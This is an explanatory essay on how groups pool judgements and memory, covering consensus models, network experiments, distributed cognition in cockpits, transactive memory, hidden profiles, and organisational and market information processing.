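People who estimate a quantity can move part of the way towards each other instead of copying outright. DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, described this as repeated averaging. In each round, person i adopts a weighted average of everyone's current estimates:

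xᵢ(next) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much person i trusts person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose Ann starts at 100 and gives 10 per cent of her weight to Bob, who starts at 200 and gives 30 per cent of his to Ann. After one round, Ann is at 110 and Bob is at 170. The gap shrinks by 40 per cent in every round, and their estimates converge on 125. This is below the plain average of 150 because Bob gives Ann three times as much weight as she gives him, so her first estimate counts three times as much as his.

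In general, if every opinion can reach every person, directly or through others, and people also give some weight to their own estimates, the group reaches a consensus of the form

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

where the x's are the first estimates and sᵢ is the influence of person i. Influence depends on who listens. Each person's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who trusts her, multiplied by how much they trust her:

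sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢwᵢⱼ

It therefore helps to be listened to by influential people. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves that a very large group that learns this way arrives at the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The proof assumes that the first estimates are independent and right on average.

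If 100 people repeatedly revise their opinions, each giving 10 per cent of the weight to a leader's opinion and the rest to their own, while the leader gives 10 per cent in total to theirs, nobody seems very deferential. But the leader ends up with half of all the influence, and the consensus is only as accurate as the average of about four independent judges. Adding thousands more followers would not raise that number above four. This happens even when the leader is well informed, because the leader's personal error no longer cancels out.

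### When influence improves a crowd

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on topics such as Switzerland's population density and crime figures. The students worked in groups of 12 and gave five successive estimates for each question. Between rounds, depending on the condition, they saw the group's average, everybody's estimates or nothing. The estimates of those who received information became more similar and the students grew more confident, but the groups did not become more accurate overall.

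Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that communication can improve a group's judgement, depending on how its members are connected. More than a thousand people took part online in groups of 40, estimating quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their estimates. In centralised networks, one person was connected to everyone else and drew the average towards that person's own estimate. This helped only if that estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth.

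These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A loss of diversity makes the crowd's estimate worse only if the average also moves away from the truth. By Page's identity, if estimates move closer together while their average stays the same, the members' average squared error falls by exactly as much as diversity does, so the crowd's error does not change. The narrowing that Lorenz's team found is still a problem for anyone who uses the spread of opinions to judge how uncertain the group is, because the truth may now lie near the edge of the range or outside it.

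Whether the average moves towards the truth depends on who changes their mind most. In an evenly connected group, each person's influence is inversely proportional to the fraction of the way they move towards their neighbours' estimates in each round. Suppose the true answer is 100. Half the members start there and move 20 per cent of the way each time, while the other half start at 160 and move 40 per cent of the way. The first half then has twice the influence of the second, and the group settles on 120, down from its original average of 130. Becker and colleagues found that participants with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less.

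The gain thus depends on more accurate people being more stubborn. A decentralised network could move away from the truth on the kind of trick question that misleads confident pairs. Lorenz's groups were also small, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

Groups can also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents discussing a four-card puzzle reached complete consensus far more often than human groups did. Even when the researchers made every discussion run to its full length, 87 per cent of groups using one model and all groups using another reached complete consensus. Consensus did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The effect remained when the researchers replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" to prevent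 the agents from recalling the well-known answer.

### Searching for better solutions

Designing a product or planning a route differs from estimating a number because the group has to find good solutions before it can choose one. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) questioned the view that more connections are always better. According to Newport's *On the Subtle Network Science of Optimal Office Communication*, they noted that many consultants were helping companies improve their networks on that assumption.

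In one simulation, agents searched for good combinations of many yes-or-no choices. If the choices don't affect each other, an agent can reach the best combination by improving them one at a time. If they do, an agent can get stuck on one of many "peaks", combinations that no single change can improve although better ones exist. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. When all the agents were in contact with each other, they improved quickly but soon settled on the same peak. When good solutions spread slowly along a chain, the agents did worse at first but better in the long run, because different parts of the chain had time to explore different peaks.

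In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite with human players. Groups of 16 searched a map for oil in an online game, and each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. The networks differed in how many steps information took to get from one player to another. Players did better in networks where it travelled quickly, even though the map had the kind of hidden peak that should have favoured slow networks. People explored more or less depending on the network and the rewards they saw, whereas the simulated agents followed a fixed rule. Each player also had only three contacts, so even the fastest network was much sparser than one in which everybody sees everybody.

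What members exchange also matters. In *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016), simulated scientists explore rival theories and tell each other about arguments for and against them. Groups that always shared what they learned were about as successful as groups that shared less, and faster. Groups that shared nothing did worst. Unlike a copied solution, which brings members to the same answer, an argument against a theory gives them a reason to explore alternatives.

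Whether extra connections help or harm a group can depend on how its members combine what they hear. Goldstone, Dubova and colleagues (2023), in *The Spread of Beliefs in Partially Modularized Communities*, simulated 200 agents who belonged to separate communities and chose among ten opinions of different quality. Suppose nine of an agent's neighbours hold an opinion worth 1 and three hold an opinion worth 2. An agent that adds up the evidence favours the first opinion, by 9 to 6, while one that averages it favours the second, by 2 to 1. Although averaging picks the better opinion in this example, the groups that added did better overall. The agents chose with some randomness, so one neighbour's opinion was weak evidence, but an opinion that many neighbours had adopted was probably good. More links between communities helped the agents that added and harmed those that averaged.

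A group can also alternate between working apart and comparing results. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, asked groups of three people to find a short route through a set of cities, a task known as the travelling salesman problem. Some participants never saw their partners' routes, some saw them after every attempt and some only after every third attempt. People who worked alone produced many poor routes, but their groups often found the best one. Groups in constant contact produced better routes on average but found the best one less often. Groups with intermittent contact did about as well on average as those in constant contact and found the best route about as often as those who worked alone.

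Breaks in contact gave the weaker members of these groups time to try their own ideas, and the strongest member could pick up parts of them. When contact was constant, the weaker members mostly copied the strongest, who had little to learn from the copies. Hutchins had described organisations that work in the same two stages. Members first form interpretations in relative isolation, so that the group as a whole is not biased even though each member may be. They then consider each other's evidence before committing to one interpretation.

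### Ants and people with the same load

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Cooperative Geometric Puzzle Solving in Ants versus Humans*, gave ants and people the same task of carrying a T-shaped load through two narrow openings. The load would fit only if they turned it the right way at the right time. The researchers built the maze in different sizes and tested ants and people both alone and in groups, with up to about 80 ants or 26 people in a group.

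Ants moving a load through a maze did better in large groups, although no single ant understands the maze. After meeting a wall, a large group keeps pulling in the same direction, while a smaller group turns back more easily. The large group's shared direction works as a short-term memory, which helps it slide the load along the wall to an opening.

People did better than ants on average, since they could see the shape of the puzzle and rule out many useless movements, but they gained nothing from working in groups. In some trials the researchers forbade participants to speak or gesture and had them wear masks and sunglasses. These groups did worse than single people because they tended to pull the load straight towards the exit. This move was wrong, but it was obvious and therefore the easiest to agree on without talking.

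More communication helped these groups but hurt Hutchins's networks, probably because the tasks differed. People carrying one load can't try several solutions at once, so they lose little by agreeing early, as long as the plan is good. They need to talk to find out who has a good plan. Ants avoid this problem because they have no rival plans to discuss and only need to feel which way the load is moving.

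### Modular wiring

The cortex has mostly local connections, which make it a modular network, one with many connections within clusters and few between them. In the simulations, this structure lets each cluster reach its own conclusion before the others influence it. In the brain, it could likewise keep an early error in one area from immediately spreading to the rest.

However, short connections also save space and energy, and the brain might be modular for that reason alone. Bernstein's participants all worked on the same problem, drawing different routes through the same cities, whereas brain areas mostly do different jobs, such as processing sound or vision. The likeness would be closer if Hawkins is right about voting between cortical columns.

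Van Overwalle and Heylighen quote a warning that "brains are not groups or societies", and add that people check whether a message is credible before they accept it. A neuron can't question the source of a signal, although its connection weights can change with experience. Goldstone and colleagues found that the same extra links helped one kind of agent and harmed another, so even if a cortex and a company had the same wiring diagram, we couldn't tell from it whether either needs more communication.

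## Memory spread across people and tools

A group keeps some of what it knows in its members' heads and a great deal on paper, screens and dials. A wiring diagram shows who can pass information to whom, but not where that information is stored. Distributed cognition is the view that a system of several people and their tools can remember, compute and decide. Hutchins developed this view by watching crews at work. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh proposed it as a foundation for research on how people use computers.

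### Landing an airliner

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins follows the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a medium-sized jet, as they prepare to land. The wings are shaped for fast flight, so to fly slowly the crew must extend panels at the front and back of the wings, called slats and flaps. If the aircraft slows too much before the panels are out, the wings can suddenly lose lift. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them. The crew must therefore make each change near a particular speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

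The crew look up these speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have little else to do. One pilot flies while the other, called the monitoring pilot here, handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems.

| Information | Where it is | What turns it into the next form |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's weight, 121,600 lb | A display on the instrument panel | The monitoring pilot finds the card for the nearest weight in a booklet |
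| The speeds for that weight, from 227 knots with no panels out to 128 knots for landing | The printed card for 122,000 lb, in view of both pilots | The monitoring pilot reads out the speeds and sets markers on one dial |
| The same speeds | Spoken words, which last only a moment | The pilot flying reads them back and sets markers on a second dial |
| The same speeds | Four sliding markers on the rim of each airspeed dial | The aircraft slows down and the needle moves towards a marker |
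| Whether it is time to change the wings | The gap between needle and marker | The pilot flying sees the gap closing and calls out the next setting |
| The new wing setting | A spoken label, then the position of a handle | The monitoring pilot moves the handle to the matching label, which moves the panels |

The pilots look up the speeds instead of calculating them, because each card lists a weight and the matching speeds. With the markers set, a pilot only has to see how close the needle is to a marker, rather than remember the number 227 until the aircraft slows down, read the dial and compare the two numbers. Hutchins therefore objects to calling the markers a memory aid. They reduce how much memory the task needs without changing the pilot's memory. The pilots still have to know which wing setting goes with each marker.

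An extra orange marker shows the target speed for the final approach, when the monitoring pilot must speak up if the speed is more than 5 knots off. The marker's base is about 10 knots wide, so the speed is acceptable if the needle points at any part of it. Pilots can therefore check the speed without subtracting, although the engineers never planned this use. They had made the base wide enough to find easily but narrow enough to hide no more than one large tick on the scale.

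The speeds end up on the card, on both dials and probably in both pilots' memories. Before landing, the crew compare the card with the dials to catch a misplaced marker. But if the monitoring pilot picked the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds, a correlated error that pooling can't remove. The crew can still catch it by comparing the weight on the card with the weight display, which is normally a few inches above.

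Hutchins, who is also a pilot, based this account on an airline's manual, more than 100 flights as an observer in the cockpit, and recordings of crews in simulators. The account explains in simplified form how the arrangement works, but it doesn't compare crews with and without markers, so it doesn't show how much safer the arrangement makes a landing.

### Finding a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins described a larger team that navigates a US Navy ship close to land. Every few minutes, sailors on both sides of the ship point a sight at a landmark and read its compass direction. They telephone the number to a recorder, who writes it in a log, and a plotter turns it into a line on a chart. The ship must lie somewhere on each line, so its position is where the lines cross. Three lines rarely cross at exactly one point, and the plotter judges how far to trust the result by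 the size of the triangle between them. The sailors taking the sightings can do their job without knowing where the ship is.

Members of this team also back each other up. Sailors typically start by taking sightings, then move up to recording and later plotting, so senior members know the junior jobs and can notice mistakes or step in. Plotting has the least backup because the fewest people have learned it.

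### Knowing who knows what

People also rely on each other to remember things. In transactive memory, the members of a group divide up what they remember and keep track of who knows what. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare it to linked computers, each with its own memory and a rough directory of what the others contain. According to Wegner (1995), people in such a system must keep their directories up to date, decide who will remember a new item, and plan how to find it again.

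People guess what strangers know from stereotypes about age and sex. Later they learn about each other's interests or agree on responsibilities, such as who pays the bills. They also notice who had access to which information. The partner who answered the phone, for instance, probably knows when the party starts.

Wegner and colleagues tested this with 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair spent about eight minutes studying 64 items from seven subjects, including food, history and television, without talking. The two then separately wrote down what they remembered, and an item counted if either of them had written it. In some pairs, the researchers had told each person which subjects to remember.

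| Average number of items per pair | Pairs left to themselves | Pairs with assigned subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

A pair can remember more in total without either person remembering more, as long as they remember different things. If each person remembers 20 of 64 items at random, about 6 will overlap and the pair will remember about 34. If they divide the subjects between them, they can remember 40.

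When left to themselves, couples did slightly better than strangers, but the researchers admit that this result is "not particularly robust". Assigning subjects hurt the couples, and this result is clearer. The researchers suggest that the new division of labour clashed with one the couples already had. Partners did agree about which of them knew more on an average of 5.5 of the 7 subjects, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing.

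*A Social Relations Analysis of Transactive Memory in Groups* (Ross, 2011) reviews later experiments by Andrea Hollingshead on how couples communicate. Couples were better at retrieving what they knew face to face than through a computer, apparently because looks and tones of voice prompted them. But when they could talk while learning words, couples recalled fewer than strangers did, because the couples didn't divide the words by their usual areas of expertise.

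Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) extended the idea to work groups. They taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later everybody worked in a group of three, where they recalled the procedure and then built a radio. People who had trained together kept the same partners, while the others met theirs for the first time. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Judges watched videotapes for signs that members specialised in different parts of the task, trusted each other's knowledge and coordinated smoothly. These signs of transactive memory explained most of the advantage of training together.

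Ross describes follow-up experiments by Moreland and colleagues which make it unlikely that groups that train together do better because of team spirit. Team-building exercises did not help people who had trained alone. People who trained in one group and then had to work in another did poorly, so general practice at working in groups was not enough either. But people who had trained alone did as well as those who had trained together if they received written notes about each member's strengths, so knowing these strengths seems to have mattered more than friendship.

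Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. Cause and effect are harder to separate in the field, because a team that does well may come to trust its members' knowledge as a result. In student engineering teams, Ross found that members only partly agreed on who the experts were, and many tended to ask either everybody or nobody. Members of the more successful teams were more likely to rely on particular colleagues. In experiments that Ross reviews, group members assumed the most talkative people were experts, although talking more was unrelated to expertise.

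### Replacing a member

A directory becomes out of date when somebody leaves. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) cites an experiment by Kyle Lewis and colleagues in which groups with one new member did worse than groups that stayed the same. They did worse even than groups in which everyone was new, so an outdated directory can be worse than none. The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute and expected that person to fill the old member's role.

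Argote and colleagues then studied 109 groups of four that built a small computer program while communicating only by text message. Each member had instructions for a different part. After half an hour of practice, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some of the groups. The newcomer received the same instructions as the person who had left, so the group lost experience of working together but no essential information.

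The effect of a newcomer depended on who could contact whom. Where everyone could message everyone, groups with a newcomer made on average 0.7 more errors than stable groups and thought of 1.3 fewer improvements to the program. Where all messages had to go through one central member, groups with a newcomer made 1.6 fewer errors and thought of 1.4 more improvements. The harm in the fully connected groups could be due to chance, but the difference in the newcomer's effect between the two kinds of network was statistically significant.

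Argote's team suggest that the fully connected groups had adapted their way of working to particular people, which a newcomer could not easily see. In the centralised groups, anyone could understand the arrangement at once, and existing members sent the newcomer a larger share of their messages. But these groups had practised together for only 30 minutes, and teams that have worked together for years have more shared knowledge to lose. Ross reports that absences in underground coal mines were followed by more accidents, perhaps because crew members knew less about each other and their surroundings.

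### Facts that nobody brings up

A group can have all the information it needs and still fail to retrieve it. This can happen in a hidden profile, where the facts that all members share favour one option, while all the facts together favour another. For example, three doctors might settle on disease X because they discuss only the symptoms they all know about, even though the full set of symptoms points to a different disease.

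Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, in which groups of four students chose a candidate for student president. When all members had complete information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information about that candidate's good qualities among the members, only 18 per cent did.

Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of bringing up any fact he or she knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while one that all four know has a chance of

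1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

or 76 per cent. The group therefore hears mostly what it already knew, even if nobody is hiding anything.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had full information. They also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations.

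Students might disagree about what makes a good president and have little reason to care. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes dealt with both problems by giving each quality a fixed score and paying participants for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Sharing more facts doesn't always lead people to a better decision. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) first gave people misleading partial information about job applicants, then had them read a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Most still failed to pick the right applicant. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt suggest that people hold on to their first preference and judge new facts in light of it. If so, a group can retrieve the information its members need without changing their decisions.

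Some changes help groups use information that only some members hold. In a murder mystery experiment that Ross describes, researchers gave groups a small transactive memory by telling members who had extra information about which suspect. These groups mentioned more unshared clues and identified the culprit more often. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* also used a murder mystery, and groups did better when they believed the clues were sufficient to solve the case than when they believed the clues only allowed a judgement.

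Talking can even interfere with recall when everyone has seen the same material. Memory Key's *Collective and individual processes in remembering* summarises experiments in which groups of three recalled less of a set of words, pictures and a story than three people who worked separately and then combined their lists. A likely reason is that hearing other people's answers disrupts the order in which each person would have searched their own memory.

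### Filing systems and neural networks

A neural network can store many items in the same connections, whereas a filing system keeps each item in its own place. John Hopfield published a well-known model of such a network in 1982. Suppose a network has eight neurons, each either on or off, and has to store two patterns. In pattern A, neurons 1 to 4 are on and the rest are off. In pattern B, the odd-numbered neurons are on and the rest are off. For each pattern, the connection weight between two neurons goes up by 1 if they are in the same state and down by 1 otherwise.

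Neuron 1 is in the same state as neuron 3 in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2. It differs from neurons 6 and 8 in both patterns, so those weights are −2. Its other weights cancel to 0. Now suppose the network receives pattern A with neuron 1 wrongly off. Counting "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, the input to neuron 1 is

2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6

The input is above zero, so the neuron switches on and completes the pattern. Even if any two of the three connections fail, the input is 2 and the neuron still switches on. The same three connections also correct neuron 1 in pattern B, so the two patterns are not stored in separate places. The network needs no directory, because part of a pattern is enough to retrieve the rest.

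However, the patterns interfere with each other, so a network of 1,000 such neurons can store only about 140 random patterns before recall breaks down. Brains also depend more on particular areas than this model does. After a surgeon removed parts of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events.

The speed cards and transactive memory are both closer to a filing system. If the only person who knows a client's history leaves, the group loses that history, and colleagues' directories still point to the person who left. Retrieval also depends on somebody asking or speaking up, whereas in Hopfield's network every neuron with a working connection contributes to the result automatically.

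Knowledge that many members share, such as how to take sightings on a ship, survives the loss of any one of them. But each experienced sailor has the whole skill, whereas no neuron holds a whole pattern. A large group of ants pulling a load is more like a brain in this respect, because the group keeps its direction when individual ants let go. However, the group can hold only one direction at a time.

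The habits of a practised team may come closest to a neural network, because they consist partly of how each member has adjusted to each of the others, and the same adjustments help with many different tasks. When people who had learned to build radios in one group moved to another, they brought their own skills but not these adjustments.

Small teams are less resistant to damage than large networks. If all N units in a group are connected to each other, each unit is involved in 2/N of the connections. Replacing one member of a team of four therefore breaks half of its working relationships, while losing one of 1,000 neurons connected in this way removes 0.2 per cent of the connections. The customs of a large population, such as queuing at a bus stop, can survive constant turnover, partly because newcomers can learn them from almost anyone.

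### Do the pilots do all the thinking?

Critics of distributed cognition accept that pilots rely on cards and dials but deny that these take part in thinking. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008) that something can be connected to a thinking process without being part of it. A cyclist's muscles drive a bicycle's wheels, for example, but the bicycle contains no muscle. They also argued that marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them, while thoughts don't depend on convention for their meaning. On this view, the number 227 on a card is not a memory until a pilot reads it.

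Robert Rupert objected that positing group minds explains nothing extra. If we know what each pilot perceives, remembers and says, and how the instruments work, we can predict what the crew will do. Saying that the cockpit also has a memory would only redescribe the same events.

Hutchins had already argued that a complete theory of each pilot's memory would not explain how the crew keep track of the speeds, because so much of the process happens outside their heads. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he accuses cognitive science of an older mistake, that of treating what people can do with tools and other people as a property of what is inside them. This is a good reason to study the whole cockpit, but Rupert could agree and still say that only the pilots think. Similarly, we have to study the rider and the bicycle together to explain how the bicycle stays upright, but we don't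 have to decide which of them is doing the balancing.

In *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), Georg Theiner makes the more specific claim that a group's memory depends on how its members are organised and is not just the sum of their individual memories. The radio experiments support this, since trained people performed worse when they were moved into new groups, even though each had learned the same task. In *How to Argue for Group Cognition* (2012), Theiner also argues that explanations at different levels need not compete. Biologists can describe natural selection among groups and among individuals at the same time, and a mechanism can be part of a larger one. Kirchhoff, in *Composition and transactive memory systems* (2016), questions whether remembering in groups fits this picture of parts making up a mechanism. Even if it does, dependence on organisation does not show that something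 thinks, because a car engine also depends on how its parts are arranged.

In *Macrocognition* (2014), Bryce Huebner replies that the same objection would apply to the brain. A person's thinking is also the work of many specialised parts, none of which understands the whole, yet nobody concludes that only the parts think. But Huebner does not credit a group with mental states if its behaviour follows from a plan that a few people made for it, because their minds are enough to explain it. The cockpit seems a weak case by this standard, because engineers and airlines designed the procedure in advance. Unlike brain areas, the pilots also understand very well what they are doing.

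Some of this dispute is about definitions. If thinking requires meanings that don't depend on anyone's conventions, no observation of a cockpit could show that the card takes part in thinking. If it requires only that a system stores representations and uses them to guide what it does, the cockpit already qualifies. Hutchins (2013) treats distributed cognition as a change of perspective, so it should be judged by its usefulness, not as a discovery about which things have minds. Neither definition settles whether a group could be conscious.

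Evidence can still answer Rupert's charge that the group level explains nothing extra. It isn't enough to show that a group remembers more than any one member, because combining separate lists has the same effect. If three people each remember half of the items independently, their combined lists will contain 87.5 per cent of them on average. A group has to recall more than that before the gain can be attributed to interaction, and groups that recall together usually fall short. *Transactive memory in small intimate groups* identifies measuring such genuine group effects as one of the main problems for this research.

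The couples' trouble with assigned subjects looks like a group effect of this kind. Wegner's team predicted it from the finding that individuals also remember less when they have to replace a familiar way of organising information with a new one. But the confusion may have arisen separately in each person, since the partners neither spoke while studying nor recalled the items together.

Better evidence would come from a rule that holds for groups with different members and tools. Some crews write their landing speeds on a plastic card, some use a printed booklet and others look them up on a computer. If the number of independent copies of the speeds and the timing of the checks predicted the crews' errors equally well in all these cockpits, a theory of the cockpit's memory would explain something that a study of each pilot would miss. If researchers had to explain the errors separately for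 each device from what the pilots see and remember, Rupert's simpler account would be better.

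## Hierarchies and markets as ways of processing information

Nobody in a company of 10,000 people can follow what all the others are doing. In the 1940s the American social scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of organisations on this limit. People can attend to very little at once and think through only a few options, so they tend to settle for one that is good enough. Organisations work within these limits by giving each person a smaller problem. For example, a steel buyer at a car factory has to find sound steel at a good price but doesn't have to decide whether the company should make cars.

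In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon described how routines and summaries also save attention. When the stock of bolts falls below a set level, a clerk orders more without thinking about it. An engineer who has examined 400 welds reports that a bridge is safe, and her managers act on the report without seeing the evidence, so they may never learn of her doubts about one of the welds.

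Dividing a problem also limits the damage when something goes wrong. In Simon's 1962 example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and whatever they are assembling falls apart when a customer interrupts. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time they add a part, a watchmaker who builds the whole watch in one go succeeds once in about 23,000 attempts. One who first makes stable groups of ten parts completes 90 per cent of the groups, and an interruption undoes only the group in hand. Andersen cites this robustness as the reason systems made of parts within parts, which don't need a boss, are so common in nature and society.

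Jay Galbraith used Simon's ideas in *Organization Design* (1974) to explain why firms have different structures. The more uncertain a task is, the less people can settle in advance and the more information they have to process while they work. Suppose a firm handles 5,000 orders a day and its rules cover 99 per cent of them. The other 50 go to a manager, who can deal with 60. If the market changes and the rules cover only 95 per cent, the manager gets 250 orders a day. The firm can reduce the amount of information it has to process, for instance by holding more stock or by giving each department everything it needs to work alone. Or it can increase the amount it is able to process, with better information systems or direct contact between departments.

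### Adding numbers in a tree

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled limited attention in a firm mathematically by representing each manager as a processor of limited capacity. A network of managers is efficient if no other network turns information into a decision as fast with fewer managers, or faster with the same number.

Suppose a firm wants the total sales of its 1,024 shops and a manager can add one figure per step. One person needs 1,024 steps. If 32 people share the work, each first adds up 32 figures, which takes 32 steps. Half of them then hand their totals to the other half, who add them to their own in a single step. Sixteen totals remain, and four more rounds reduce them to eight, four, two and one. The job takes 32 + 5 = 37 steps. In general, as Schulte and Grüner (2003) explain in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making,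 I*, P people can combine N items in

N/P + log₂P

steps, if the numbers divide evenly.

| People | Steps to add 1,024 figures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 |
| 64 | 22 |
| 128 | 15 |
| 512 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 11 |

The first 31 extra people save 987 steps, and the next 992 save only 26. With more staff, reading the raw figures takes fewer steps, but each doubling of the staff adds another round of combining totals.

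The shape of the organisation also affects how long the job takes. If 32 people share the work of adding 1,024 figures and report to one boss, they each take 32 steps to add their share, and the boss takes another 32 to add their totals, making 64. With 64 subordinates, the job takes 80 steps. A pyramid of 31 managers, in which everyone above the bottom level has two subordinates, takes 72, because the upper levels have nothing to do at first. In Radner's tree, everyone starts on the raw figures, including the person who ends up at the top.

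Schulte and Grüner studied what happens when managers make mistakes. In their model, managers look for the best of many projects by comparing two at a time. If each comparison is right 90 per cent of the time and there are 1,024 projects, their formulas give one person working alone less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the best, compared with 7 per cent for the boss with 32 subordinates and 16 per cent for Radner's tree of 32 people. Brains and swarms gathering evidence become less accurate when they decide faster, but here the fastest structure is also the most accurate, because the best project has to win fewer comparisons. The model assumes that a manager is as likely to confuse an excellent project with a terrible one as with a close rival. Real managers would do better, and missing the best project matters little if the second best is nearly as good.

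The tree works only for operations such as adding or finding a maximum, where people can combine partial results in any grouping. Designing an engine is different, because a change to one part can spoil another. The tree also depends on managers reporting what they find without distorting it. The figures in the example all arrive at once, whereas a real firm receives new ones every day. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* points out that a manager reading a subordinate's report can't read current data at the same time. Under those conditions, delegating work doesn't always make decisions faster.

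### One approval or two

Firms often have to decide whether to go ahead with a project without being sure it is good. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how the arrangement of reviewers affects the result. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it, just as an author turned down by one publisher can be accepted by another.

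Suppose two reviewers each accept 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Both accept a good project with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. At least one accepts it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 64% | 9% |
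| Either of two reviewers can approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three reviewers must approve | 90% | 22% |

Which of the two-person rules is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 100 good and 100 bad proposals, requiring two approvals rejects 16 more good ones and 21 more bad ones than a single reviewer would. This is worthwhile if a bad project loses more than 16/21, or about 76 per cent, of what a good one gains. If it loses less, it is better to let either reviewer approve, which accepts 16 more good proposals and 21 more bad ones than a single reviewer would. When only one proposal in five is good, the threshold falls to 19 per cent, so requiring two approvals is worthwhile much more often. An airline should want several approvals before anyone modifies an aircraft. A foundation that makes small grants for risky research, where one success can make up for many failures,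 may do better to let any reviewer approve.

A committee of three that decides by majority does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it needs up to three reviews for each project. Under the two-person rules, the second reviewer sees only the proposals the first accepted, or only those the first rejected, which in this example is about half of them. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the gain from further evaluation against its cost. Sah (1991) compares the problem with building reliable machines from unreliable components. A well-known theorem shows that enough components of limited reliability can make a completely reliable system, but Sah objects that this takes infinitely many components and so, to an economist, an infinite cost. Extra reviewers would also add less if their errors were correlated.

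A single neuron can apply either of the two-person rules. If it has two inputs with a weight of 1 each, a threshold of 1.5 requires both to be active, while a threshold of 0.5 requires only one.

### What prices convey

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on has never been written down, so managers can't add it up. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details because whoever compiles them has to lump together goods that differ in quality or location. By the time a planner had collected the details, many would be out of date. Hayek, who was answering the socialist economist Oskar Lange, concluded that the people on the spot should decide. They still need a way to coordinate their decisions with everyone else's.

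In Hayek's account, prices coordinate people's decisions with very little communication. If tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it, its price goes up, and people who use tin begin to economise without knowing why. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so people who have never bought tin adjust as well. Hayek compared a producer to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He accepted that the adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well when they are rigid.

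The economist Vernon Smith tested part of this idea in classroom markets described in 1962. In one of them, 11 buyers each had a card stating the most they could pay, from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents. Eleven sellers had cards stating the least they could accept, over the same range. Each person could trade one unit per round and knew only their own card. Across all 22 cards, supply matched demand at $2.00, where six buyers and six sellers were willing to trade. The traders called out offers until somebody accepted. In five successive rounds, the average price was $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03.

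The group found a price that none of its members had the information to calculate. But the cards stayed the same from round to round, whereas Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when circumstances change. It is also unclear how much the traders' intelligence contributed. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a similar market with programs that made random offers and were barred only from trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, so the market's rules must account for much of the success. These programs are one of the closer parallels to neurons, since each had almost no information. A trader's wealth also works rather like a connection weight.

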